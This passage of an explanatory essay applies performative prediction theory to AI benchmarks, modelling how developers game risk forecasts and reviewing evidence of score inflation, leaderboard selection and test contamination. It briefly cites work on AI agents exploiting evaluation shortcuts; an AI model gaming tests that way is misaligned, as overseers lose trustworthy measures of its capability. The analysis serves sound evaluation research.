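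Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. With a factor of 0.2, three refits remove 99 per cent of the initial distance, but with a factor of 0.9, removing that much takes 44. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that loan applicants may need years to adapt to a new lending rule, and concludes that repeated refitting is practical mainly when the forecaster can simulate the response. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster sees the whole distribution. With a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues can only guarantee that the rule ends up near the stable one. Even that guarantee requires a sample at each refit whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded per case.

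The larger difficulty is that nobody knows ε for most real problems. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* found no work that had recorded a full response map from real deployments. To record one, researchers would have to try many rules on a real population and wait each time for people to adjust. Most experiments instead take an existing dataset and add an invented response.

### Cycles and runaway corrections

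Perdomo and colleagues show with small examples that refitting can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. In one, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A dangerous road would behave this way if the authorities closed it whenever the forecast chance of an accident reached 50 per cent. A forecast of 1 closes the road, so there is no accident, and the refitted forecast is 0. The road then stays open, an accident happens, and the next forecast is 1. No stable forecast exists, and each refitted forecast is as wrong as possible. A constant forecast of one half would give a squared error of only a quarter, the lowest possible. Because the outcome jumps at a threshold, the continuity argument from 1954 does not apply either. A rule that triggers safeguards at a certain score could cause a similar jump.

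A response can also be continuous but too strong. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast. With ε = 1.5, a forecaster who starts at 1 will refit to 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and the numbers keep growing. The stable forecast is −2, but refitting moves away from it unless the forecaster starts exactly there. With ε = 1, no stable forecast exists.

The shape of the loss is just as important. If the loss is a straight line rather than a bowl, the best fit always lies at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which repeated refitting makes the best fit alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the response is. They also construct a cycle for a strongly convex loss with a sharp corner.

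These examples show that the theorem would be false without its conditions, but they do not show that refitting fails in every problem that violates one. A stable rule exists under weaker conditions, though refitting may not find it. For example, one exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the map is ε-sensitive and the permitted rules form a closed, bounded range.

### Stable rules that perform badly

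Stability would matter less if stable rules could be far worse than the best available. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the two cannot be far apart:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. On the stable rule's data, the optimal rule's loss is higher than the stable rule's by at least γ/2 times the square of the distance between the two rules. Using the optimal rule also changes the data, which can lower its loss by at most Lε times the distance. The optimal rule's overall loss can't be higher than the stable rule's, so the distance is at most 2Lε/γ.

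This bound can be loose. For the coin it is 0.4, although the true distance is 0.083 and θ ranges only from 0 to 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable rule can even be the worst one available. In a one-dimensional version of their example, the data are a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Both β and γ are 1, so refitting converges whenever ε is below 1.

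Suppose ε = 0.6 and we start at θ = 1, which produces z = 0.6 and a loss of −0.1. (Lower is better, even below zero.) The best fit to these data is θ = 0.6, which appears to reduce the loss to −0.18. Once it is in use, though, z falls to 0.36 and the loss rises to −0.036. The next refit also appears to reduce the loss but increases it once in use. The process converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest that any rule can have. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the best rules have a loss of −10, and widening the range increases the difference without limit.

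In this example, the stable rule becomes the worst one once ε exceeds γ/(2β), which is half the limit for convergence. Miller and colleagues show more generally that the performative risk is convex if ε is no higher than γ/(2β) and the response map meets a further condition on how it treats averages of rules. A forecaster can then find the optimal rule by making small changes and keeping those that help. Between the two limits, refitting always converges, but it may find a very bad rule.

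Stability can also be completely uninformative about a rule's error. Miller and colleagues describe a self-fulfilling case in which the average outcome equals the forecast, whatever the forecast is. Every rule is then stable, but outcomes vary more around higher forecasts, so a forecast of zero has the lowest error. They compare this with a student who hears a prediction of failure, stops studying and fails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

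Miller and colleagues' remedy is for the forecaster to try randomly chosen rules, estimate how the data shift with θ, and then calculate which rule would do best given that shift. For the coin, two announcements are enough if the response is linear. Announcing even odds leads to 70 per cent heads, and announcing 70 per cent leads to 74 per cent, so ε is 0.2 and the best θ is 0.333. A forecaster who merely refits also has both results but uses only the latest one.

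In a simulation of bank lending with a weak response, this method needed a few thousand samples, while a general search method had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate in this case than methods based on retraining. With a strong response, this method lost only a little accuracy, but Miller and colleagues could not get useful accuracy from the general search. However, a public evaluator could hardly publish a series of random forecast rules to see how developers responded. The calculated optimum may also lie outside the range of rules anyone has tried, as it does for the coin, so the forecaster has to assume that the response follows the same pattern there.

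The optimum is also a debatable goal for a forecaster. Performative risk measures only accuracy, and a rule can become more accurate by making the world more predictable in a harmful way. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model whose prediction that a patient will die leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Miller and colleagues agree that in social settings the loss has to weigh accuracy against the other effects of using the rule. A forecaster who wants calibrated probabilities also has reason to prefer the stable rule for the coin, since the outcome it gives a 75 per cent chance happens 75 per cent of the time.

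### Banks, applicants and games with a leader

So far the response map has been a given. Strategic classification, an older area of research, derives it from people's incentives. A bank publishes a rule for predicting which applicants will default on a loan. Each applicant has true features x, such as the number of open credit lines, and can present changed features x′ at a cost. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises the benefit under the bank's rule minus the cost of the change:

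u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

Perdomo and colleagues assume that an applicant's benefit rises steadily as the predicted risk falls, and that the penalty for changing features grows with the square of the change. The applicant's best choice is then x′ = x − εθ, where θ is the bank's weights and a higher ε means that features are easier to change. If the bank gives a feature a weight of 2 and ε is 0.5, every applicant lowers that feature by one unit. If the bank doubles the weight, they lower it by two. The ease of changing features therefore determines how sensitive the response map is to the bank's weights.

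Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the followers react to it. If the bank takes the applicants' reactions into account, its best move is the performatively optimal rule. A bank that keeps refitting its rule, each time assuming that the applications will stay the same, ends up at a stable rule if the process converges.

To test this, Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and let simulated applicants change three of the ten features. Repeatedly refitting the bank's rule converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but failed to converge when they responded strongly. The researchers also tried adjusting the rule by one small step per round. This converged for weak responses even though none of the values they tested met the condition that guarantees convergence in theory, so a forecaster's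 predictions may still converge when that condition isn't met.

In the simulation, changing a feature does not affect whether an applicant repays. The benchmark equivalent is preparation that raises the score without changing the capability. The general framework also allows the outcome to change, as it would if an applicant took a better job or a developer improved a model's real abilities.

A common objection to the theory has less force for benchmarks. The objection is that D(θ) depends on the exact numbers in the rule, which people affected by a forecast seldom know. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* quotes a remark that people are unlikely to react to a model's exact parameters unless most of them are data scientists. AI developers nearly fit that exception, especially when the evaluator publishes the weights and thresholds.

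### Responses that build up over time

The basic theory assumes that when the forecaster uses a rule, the data move immediately to D(θ) and stay there. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) instead replaces the response map with a transition map, Tr(θ, Q), so that the new data depend on both the rule and Q, the distribution from the previous round.

In a simple version, a fixed share of the population keeps its old behaviour in each round while the rest responds fully. Suppose half the coins keep their old behaviour each round. If the forecaster moves from even odds to an announcement of 70 per cent and keeps it there, the true chance of heads rises from 70 to 72, 73 and 73.5 per cent, towards 74. If the forecaster instead refits every round, θ goes through 0.2, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239, and still approaches 0.25, but more slowly than before. A forecaster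 who measured the response after one round would see only half of it, estimate ε at 0.1, and calculate an optimum of 0.25 instead of 0.333.

Stability is now a property of a rule and a distribution together. The distribution must stay the same while the rule is in use, and the rule must be the best fit to that distribution. Repeated refitting still converges to such a pair if the transition map is not too sensitive to either the rule or the earlier data. The upper bound on the distance between stable and long-run optimal rules becomes 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), which is a quarter larger than the original bound at ε = 0.2 and twice as large at ε = 0.5.

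*Dissecting Performative Prediction* also describes a version in which one group responds to the current rule, another to the previous one, and so on. This version may fit AI models better, because developers who started training at different times will have seen different versions of a benchmark. A refit would then use data that mixes responses to several rules.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes fewer assumptions than earlier work, letting the data depend in any way on the rules used so far, as the habits of a music platform's listeners may depend on years of recommendations. Its result is correspondingly weaker. It concerns a stable sequence of rules, meaning that no single fixed rule would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. The result does not cover the data that a different sequence would have produced.

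The response map can also change for outside reasons, which is the ordinary drift that the basic theory excludes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore compares the forecaster with a moving series of stable or optimal rules instead of a single target. Under drift, corrections that never shrink to zero do not prove that the response is too strong, because the stable rule may be moving. But refitting converges faster when part of the data never responds. If half of the coins ignored the forecast, the overall ε would fall to 0.1 and the refits would go from 0.2 to 0.22 to 0.222, already very close to their limit.

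### Several forecasters at once

A developer may face benchmarks from several evaluators, each of whom refits a rule using models built with all the benchmarks in view. The research usually calls such forecasters "deployers", and its standard example is banks that share customers. In one setting covered by *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, all the forecasters draw on the same data, D(θ₁, …, θₙ), which depend on all their rules together.

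Two evaluators who would each be safe alone can destabilise each other. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 + εθ with ε = 0.6, and a single evaluator who keeps refitting settles at 2.5. If the outcome responds equally to two evaluators, it is 1 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. When both start at 1 and refit at the same time, θ₁ and θ₂ each go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and never settle. Each evaluator would see a response of 0.6 to their own rule and might conclude that it was within the safe range.

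With several forecasters, stability can mean two things. In the original definition, each forecaster's rule is the best one for the current data. In a Nash equilibrium, each rule is the best one after allowing for its own effect on the data, with the other forecasters' rules held fixed. Under fairly strict assumptions, including that the data respond linearly to the rules, these two solutions coincide and also minimise the forecasters' total risk. Under other conditions, the rules can change chaotically.

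Each forecaster may also have its own population that responds to the other forecasters' rules too, as when a bank's customers watch what other banks do. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the populations respond weakly enough, simultaneous refitting again converges to a unique equilibrium. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe another case, in which each forecaster influences only its own population but all must agree on a common rule. Whether a stable rule exists then depends on the populations' average sensitivity, so a population that responds strongly need not prevent agreement if the others respond weakly.

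## A worked model of a risk forecast refitted after developers respond

The general theorems give conditions under which refitting converges, but an evaluator can't apply them without some idea of how developers respond. Each part of the theory has a counterpart in a test such as Breach-100.

| In the theory | On a benchmark |
| --- | --- |
| Rule θ | The published recipe that turns scores into forecasts of harm |
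| Case Z | One AI model, with its score and the harm that follows its release |
| Response map D(θ) | The scores and harms of the models that developers build once they know the rule |
| Decoupled risk | The average error of a proposed rule on models built under the current rule |
| Performative risk | The average error of a rule on the models built under that same rule |

The response map is the hardest of these to specify. Researchers usually derive it from incentives, as they do for banks and loan applicants. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) does this for benchmarks. In its model, a designer publishes a weight for each test item, and a laboratory decides how much effort to put into pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the cost of effort grows with the square of effort, the laboratory's optimal effort is proportional to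 the published weights. The designer wants useful AI, so items that are easy to improve should get more weight, other things being equal. Someone forecasting harm has nearly the opposite interest, because effort that changes a score without changing the harm makes the score less informative.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this second problem, with examples such as a search engine whose rankings website owners try to influence. The model below applies a special case of the paper's model to a benchmark. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from real developers.

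### Capability, score and effort

Let c be an AI model's capability, relative to the average and in units that make its variance 1. Harm equals c, and before the evaluator publishes anything, so does the score. Afterwards the score also includes test-specific effort, u:

s = c + u

The evaluator forecasts harm as θs, where s is the score and θ, now a single number, is its weight. The first published rule has θ = 1 because scores used to match harm exactly.

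Suppose a developer gains b for each unit that the forecast rises. For a developer who mainly wants to avoid safeguards, b is negative. Effort costs u²/(2g), where g is larger for developers who can move a score cheaply. One more unit of effort brings in bθ and costs u/g, so the developer stops when these are equal:

u = aθ, where a = bg

Developers differ in both b and g. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models rivals who find different capabilities easy to improve and therefore keep different strengths even when they all compete on the same tests. The kind of training that takes the fewest resources also varies from question to question. In tests on a family of small models, Haupt and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, took the fewest resources for half of the questions, and reinforcement learning did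 for a third.

Assume for now that a averages zero across developers, is independent of capability and has variance k. If half of developers are like Alder, with a = 2, and half are like Birch, with a = −2, then k is 4. Under the first rule, Alder's model scores two units too high and Birch's two units too low, so two equally capable models score four standard deviations apart.

The outcome depends on how much effort varies compared with capability. If the stakes doubled for every developer, each a would double and k would rise from 4 to 16. k would also rise to 16 if the stakes stayed the same but the spread of capability halved, as it might when leading developers catch up with one another.

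### Refitting the weight

To refit, the evaluator looks for the weight with the smallest squared error on the latest models. This is the covariance of harm and score divided by the variance of the score. Effort is independent of capability, so the covariance is still 1, but the variance has grown to 1 + kθ². The new weight is therefore

θ(next) = 1/(1 + kθ²)

With k = 4, the first refit lowers the weight from 1 to 0.20. Developers then have little reason to prepare, so scores become informative again and the next refit raises the weight to 0.86. The next two refits give 0.25 and 0.80, and the swings narrow very slowly towards 0.50. With k = 1, the weight goes through 0.50, 0.80 and 0.61 and soon gets close to 0.68.

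These limits are the stable rules, for which θ = 1/(1 + kθ²), or

kθ³ + θ = 1

The share of the variation in harm that the score explains is also 1/(1 + kθ²), so under a stable rule it equals θ. The score explained all the variation before publication, but under the stable rule it explains 68 per cent if k is 1 and 50 per cent if k is 4. Refitting makes the best use of the less informative scores but cannot recover the information lost through developers' effort.

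### Why the best rule relies less on the test

The expected squared error of a rule on the models it brings about is

(1 − θ)² + kθ⁴

The first part is the error from giving real capability less than its full weight. The second is the effort that gets into the forecast: effort has variance kθ², and multiplying the score by θ multiplies this variance by θ². The total is lowest when

2kθ³ + θ = 1

The extra factor of 2 appears because a lower weight both reduces the influence of whatever effort developers have made and gives them less reason to make any. Refitting accounts for only the first effect. The table shows the squared errors, with the weights in brackets.

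| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First rule, never revised | 1 (1) | 4 (1) | 20 (1) |
| Test ignored | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Stable rule | 0.32 (0.68) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.68 (0.32) |
| Optimal rule | 0.29 (0.59) | 0.46 (0.42) | 0.64 (0.26) |

If k is 4, an evaluator who never revises the first rule has four times the error of one who ignores the test and forecasts average harm for every model. The stable rule has half the error of that average forecast, and the optimal rule has only slightly less, so the stable rule does much better here than in the example from Miller and colleagues.

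Refitting would undo the optimal rule, as it did with the coin. When k = 4, the optimal weight is 0.42, but a weight of 0.59 would fit the resulting models better. Frankel and Kartik divide the error into the part that would remain with the best linear use of the scores and the part that comes from using them differently. The two parts are 0.50 and zero under the stable rule, and about 0.41 and 0.05 under the optimal rule. With the optimal rule, the evaluator accepts the small avoidable error because it keeps the scores more informative.

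A single public evaluator might be able to resist raising the weight, but Frankel and Kartik argue that evaluators who compete with each other cannot, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to other banks. Insurers who priced AI risk from the same benchmark would presumably face the same problem.

### When the corrections stop shrinking

Near the stable rule, each refit turns a small error in the weight into an error in the other direction, 2(1 − θ) times as large. These errors shrink at a steady rate only if the stable weight is above one half, which means that k is below 4. (At exactly 4 they still shrink, but more and more slowly.) When k is above 4, the weight ends up alternating between two values, each of which is the refit of the other. The two values add up to 1 and their product is 1/k, so they are

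θ = (1 ± √(1 − 4/k))/2

For k = 20, the weight alternates between 0.95 and 0.05. When it is 0.95, developers prepare so much that the score explains only 5 per cent of the variation in harm, so the evaluator reduces the weight to 0.05. Developers then mostly stop preparing, and the score explains 95 per cent of the variation, but the forecast hardly uses it. The squared error averages about 8.5 over the cycle, so the evaluator would do much better to ignore the test.

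There is still a stable rule for k = 20, with a weight of 0.32, but refitting on only the latest models doesn't reach it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* suggests refitting on the whole history of data instead. Its general guarantee also requires the forecaster to choose at random among past rules, but in this example pooling the data is enough. If each round produces the same number of models, the refitted weights are 0.05, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.16, and they continue to rise towards 0.32. However, the evaluator spends many rounds with a rule that gives the test too little weight.

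With one evaluator, the most complicated behavior in the worked model is alternation. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove that large updates by several forecasters can produce chaos. An evaluator can also try to reduce k by changing the test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated keeping test questions private, which narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

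### When effort does not average zero

If more developers are like Alder than like Birch, the average of a is positive. Suppose it is 1. Effort then raises the average score by θ and the average forecast by θ², but does not change harm. The first rule's forecasts are too high by 1 on average, and a rule with a weight of 0.50 gives forecasts that are too high by 0.25 on average. If the average of a is −1, as it might be on a test whose main consequence is extra safeguards, the forecasts are too low by the same amounts.

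The evaluator can correct this bias by adding or subtracting a constant, as with the ten-point correction on Breach-100. This doesn't change the best weight, because information is lost only when some developers put in more effort than others. But the evaluator calculates the constant from models built under the previous rule, so the constant is wrong whenever the weight has just changed. If k is 20 and the average of a is 1, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.95 makes the next forecasts about 0.85 too high on average.

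Effort may also depend on capability. Suppose developers of weak models raise their scores to impress customers, while developers of strong models lower theirs to avoid safeguards, each by θ/5 times the model's distance from the average. Scores are then closer together than the models' true capabilities, and raising the weight from the original 1 to about 1.38 makes every forecast exactly right. Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimal weight is above 1 if the negative correlation between effort and capability is strong enough compared with the spread of effort. An evaluator who automatically discounts scores after publication could therefore make forecasts for the most dangerous models even less accurate.

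All of these results assume that effort never changes the harm. If half of each unit of effort were a real gain in capability, the stable weight for k = 4 would be 0.68 instead of 0.50.

### Thresholds and sudden responses

In the worked model, every small increase in the forecast helps or hurts a developer slightly more. But a rule that requires safeguards above a score of 60 gives developers no reason to lower a score from 75 to 65. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that rational people with full information respond to such a cutoff by moving exactly to it or not moving at all.

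Suppose that developers will lower a model's score on Breach-100 by up to ten points to avoid safeguards, and that a model is dangerous if its honest score would be 60 or more. If safeguards apply at 60 or above, dangerous models with honest scores from 60 to 69 will avoid them. If safeguards apply at 50 or above, models with honest scores in the 50s can still avoid them but dangerous models can't, so the rule flags all the dangerous models and no others.

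If a few developers never adjust their scores, some of their models score in the 50s and get unnecessary safeguards. The latest data contain no dangerous model with a score below 60, so refitting moves the threshold back to 60, and the dangerous models again go without safeguards. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable rules no longer exist in their basic setting once any fraction of the population does not respond strategically.

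Real scores often lack the pattern that this theory predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores in 2003 showed no visible jump at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans, and that restaurant ratings on Yelp showed none where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers were adjusting them, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which people aim at slightly wrong targets. These errors smooth the overall response and make stable rules possible again.

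AI developers probably fall somewhere in between. They can run a public test on their own models as often as they like before release, which gives them some of the control that the New York teachers had. But training results are hard to predict exactly, which would blur the response.

A threshold can also change the outcome. In Wisconsin schools, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, students' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which schools offer extra help. Similarly, safeguards may prevent the harm that a high forecast predicted. In the worked model, however, harm equals capability whatever the forecast is.

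### Few developers and slow training

The variance k makes most sense for a large population of developers who each take the rule as given, but real data are much sparser. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and filled only 23.3 per cent of the table, or about 20 models per benchmark. Suppose an evaluator had 20 independent models, knew the harm from each, and was already using the stable rule for k = 4. If capability and effort are roughly normally distributed, the refitted weight would have a standard error of about 0.11, so chance alone could move it from 0.50 to 0.30 or 0.70. Models from the same developer are also likely to have the same a, which makes the estimate even less certain.

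When there are few developers, each one's choice also depends on the others. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, the return on an improvement depends on how rivals perform, so a developer's *a* is not fixed. Large developers may also try to change the test itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds this possibility to an economic model and finds that firms have more reason to influence a benchmark's weights when more depends on the scores. The worked model excludes this influence because only the evaluator chooses θ.

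The quadratic cost is another simplification. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a developer chooses which of a benchmark's datasets to train on and how much to raise the score on each. If the main cost is a fixed amount per dataset, a developer who trains on a dataset at all might as well raise its score as high as possible. Small cuts to θ would then have no effect on this developer until the reward fell below the fixed cost, when all the effort would stop at once.

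Training also takes time, so new models may reflect an old rule. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* includes an example in which past responses reinforce new ones, which halves the maximum response strength at which refitting still settles. In the worked model, slow adjustment can instead help refitting settle. Suppose k is 20 and developers move only halfway to their preferred effort in each round. After the first rule, the refitted weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.33, and they settle near 0.32 instead of alternating. The paper also analyses a cautious strategy in which the forecaster waits for the response to settle before refitting. In the worked model, waiting would bring back the swings between 0.95 and 0.05, because developers would have time to respond fully to each rule.

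But if every developer trains for the previous rule, the limit is still 4, and above it the cycle takes four rounds instead of two. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that either side can lead, depending on how often each one updates. The evaluator leads in the worked model, but would be responding to developers if it refitted after every release and they planned a year ahead.

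### Progress and unobserved harm

A low weight makes forecasts more accurate within one generation of models, but it also makes them too low for the next generation if capability rises. If the next generation is one unit more capable on average and average effort doesn't change, harm rises by 1, but a rule with a weight of 0.50 predicts a rise of only 0.50, and the optimal rule for k = 4 predicts 0.42.

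Refitting can correct this if progress is slow enough. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves that the total extra error from refitting, compared with always using the current stable rule, is limited by the starting error and the total distance the stable rule moves. The extra error can therefore stay small if capabilities improve gradually, but not if they improve in large, irregular jumps. The worked model also has no maximum score, so it does not capture the loss of information near the top of the scale that MNIST illustrates and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds on many benchmarks.

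The most serious limit of refitting is that it requires data on harm. With such data, one round would be enough to estimate k. If the refitted weight after the first rule is 0.20, then 1/(1 + k) = 0.20 and k is 4, so the evaluator could go directly to the stable or optimal rule. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can determine in advance how much optimisation a measure can withstand before it fails. In the worked model, the evaluator therefore does not know k before publishing the rule. For severe harms that are very rare, the evaluator may not learn it afterwards either. The first rule would then stay in use with a squared error of k, and the evaluator could not tell whether it was better or worse than ignoring the test.

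## Training that raises scores more than capability

In the worked model, a forecast's error depended on how much effort developers put into the specific test. Real developers rarely disclose this, because most keep their training data private. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) estimated the effect without access to the data, by giving every model the same extra training and checking which differences in score remained.

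### Equal preparation for 56 models

The study tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024: MMLU and GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The researchers split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to describe new pretraining practices around then. Some developers added examples of instructions and good answers to the pretraining text. Stability AI rewrote part of its data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for their Gemma and Llama 3 models by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixes produced.

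Newer models might also do better because developers spent more computing power on them. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted an equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + δN + r + error

Newer models were more accurate than older ones pretrained with the same computing power, by an average of about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. In both groups, models do no better than random guessing until computing power reaches a threshold. Above that threshold, accuracy rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of computing power.

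The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training. Some models that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit gains.

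Another possibility is that heavy fine-tuning hides differences of any kind, so the researchers tried to reproduce the newer models' lead in older ones. They fine-tuned some older models and compared them with unmodified copies. The fine-tuned models led by about as much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once both groups received the same further training.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. Evaluators normally score ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and in this format newer models had no lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the four options under each question, as MMLU does, newer models took a large lead. Removing the list of options from MMLU eliminated their lead on that test. Memorised MMLU questions could not explain a lead that appears on other tests when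 the format changes, so practice with multiple choice is a better explanation than contamination.

MMLU scores rose mainly because models got better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they knew more. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of problems can solve more of them, and its users benefit from this as soon as it is released. Equal fine-tuning compares what models could do after the same preparation, which can differ from what they do on release. The score after fine-tuning may be the better guide to a model's risk if anyone can download and fine-tune it, but its ability on release matters more if people can only use the developer's version.

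The adjustment also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. The adjustment also cut the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power to about a sixth of its original size.

Equal fine-tuning requires the evaluator to have computing power and plenty of relevant data. A developer with better private data than the evaluator can find may still keep a lead. Even so, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends this protocol, called train-before-test, as a default part of benchmarking.

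### Picking the best of 27

A developer can also raise a score without training for the test, by entering several versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The study examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025.

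"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the score they liked. In the first three months of 2025, the paper counted ten private versions from Google, 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories.

Each measured score is the model's true level plus some luck in who voted and what they asked. Suppose this luck has a standard deviation of ten points and all the versions are equally good. On average, the higher of two scores will be about six points too high, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20, even though the model's capability is unchanged.

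Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A developer who may discard the lower score can therefore gain rank by luck. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model that differed slightly in their strengths. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and part of that gap may be real. When versions differ, picking the higher scorer tends to find one that voters prefer, but by less than its score suggests. New votes on the chosen version would remove the part that came from luck.

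Taking part also gives developers training material, because they receive the requests that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data from the site and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. Some 7.3 per cent of the requests made in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

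To measure the effect of such data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on training mixes containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. They compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the comparisons respectively. On MMLU they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data did not improve academic knowledge.

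Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the gains, because MMLU does not test whether people like a reply. A model that writes replies people like more has improved in a way that matters to its users. The experiment also used a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge instead of the site's voters. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

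Developers who report results from many tests can also leave out those on which a model does badly, or use a different version of the model for each test. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Every score reported this way may be correct, but no single model has all the abilities listed, so a forecast that combines those abilities would describe a model that nobody can use.

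### Leaked questions and solutions

Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that shares long strings of words with a test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on how AI agents exploit shortcuts, cites research showing that paraphrased questions get past these filters. A new dataset derived from the benchmark can also get past them if it doesn't copy the benchmark's wording.

Evidence of memorisation is often hard to interpret. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 correctly filled in a hidden part of the answers to MMLU questions 57 per cent of the time, well above chance. A model that had seen the questions could do this, but one that knew the subject well and understood how people write exam questions would also beat chance to some extent.

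A leak can change which model ranks first without covering the whole benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to reach the top, assuming that training on a part puts the model first on that part. On a leaderboard of 22 models that averages scores across MMLU's 57 subjects, the median model would need training on 16 subjects. If the leaderboard counts how often a model beats each rival on each subject, the median model would need training on 44 or 45. These numbers measure how exposed a leaderboard is, and they don't show that any developer has trained on a test this way.

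SWE-bench Verified is the most fully documented case of contamination in a test that a developer used for safety decisions. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed faulty ones. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 public software projects. The model sees the report and the old code and must write a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI used progress on such tasks in its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test.

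The human fix for every task is on the public web, in projects that AI developers commonly use as training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting called "edit_only", which isn't in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

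OpenAI then used GPT-5, which had the solutions, to question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns and draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI checked the strongest examples to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

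This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. Remembered details can also be useful, since a programmer working with that version of the software would want to know about "edit_only". But they will not help the model repair a program that nobody has written about, which is the ability that a high score seems to show.

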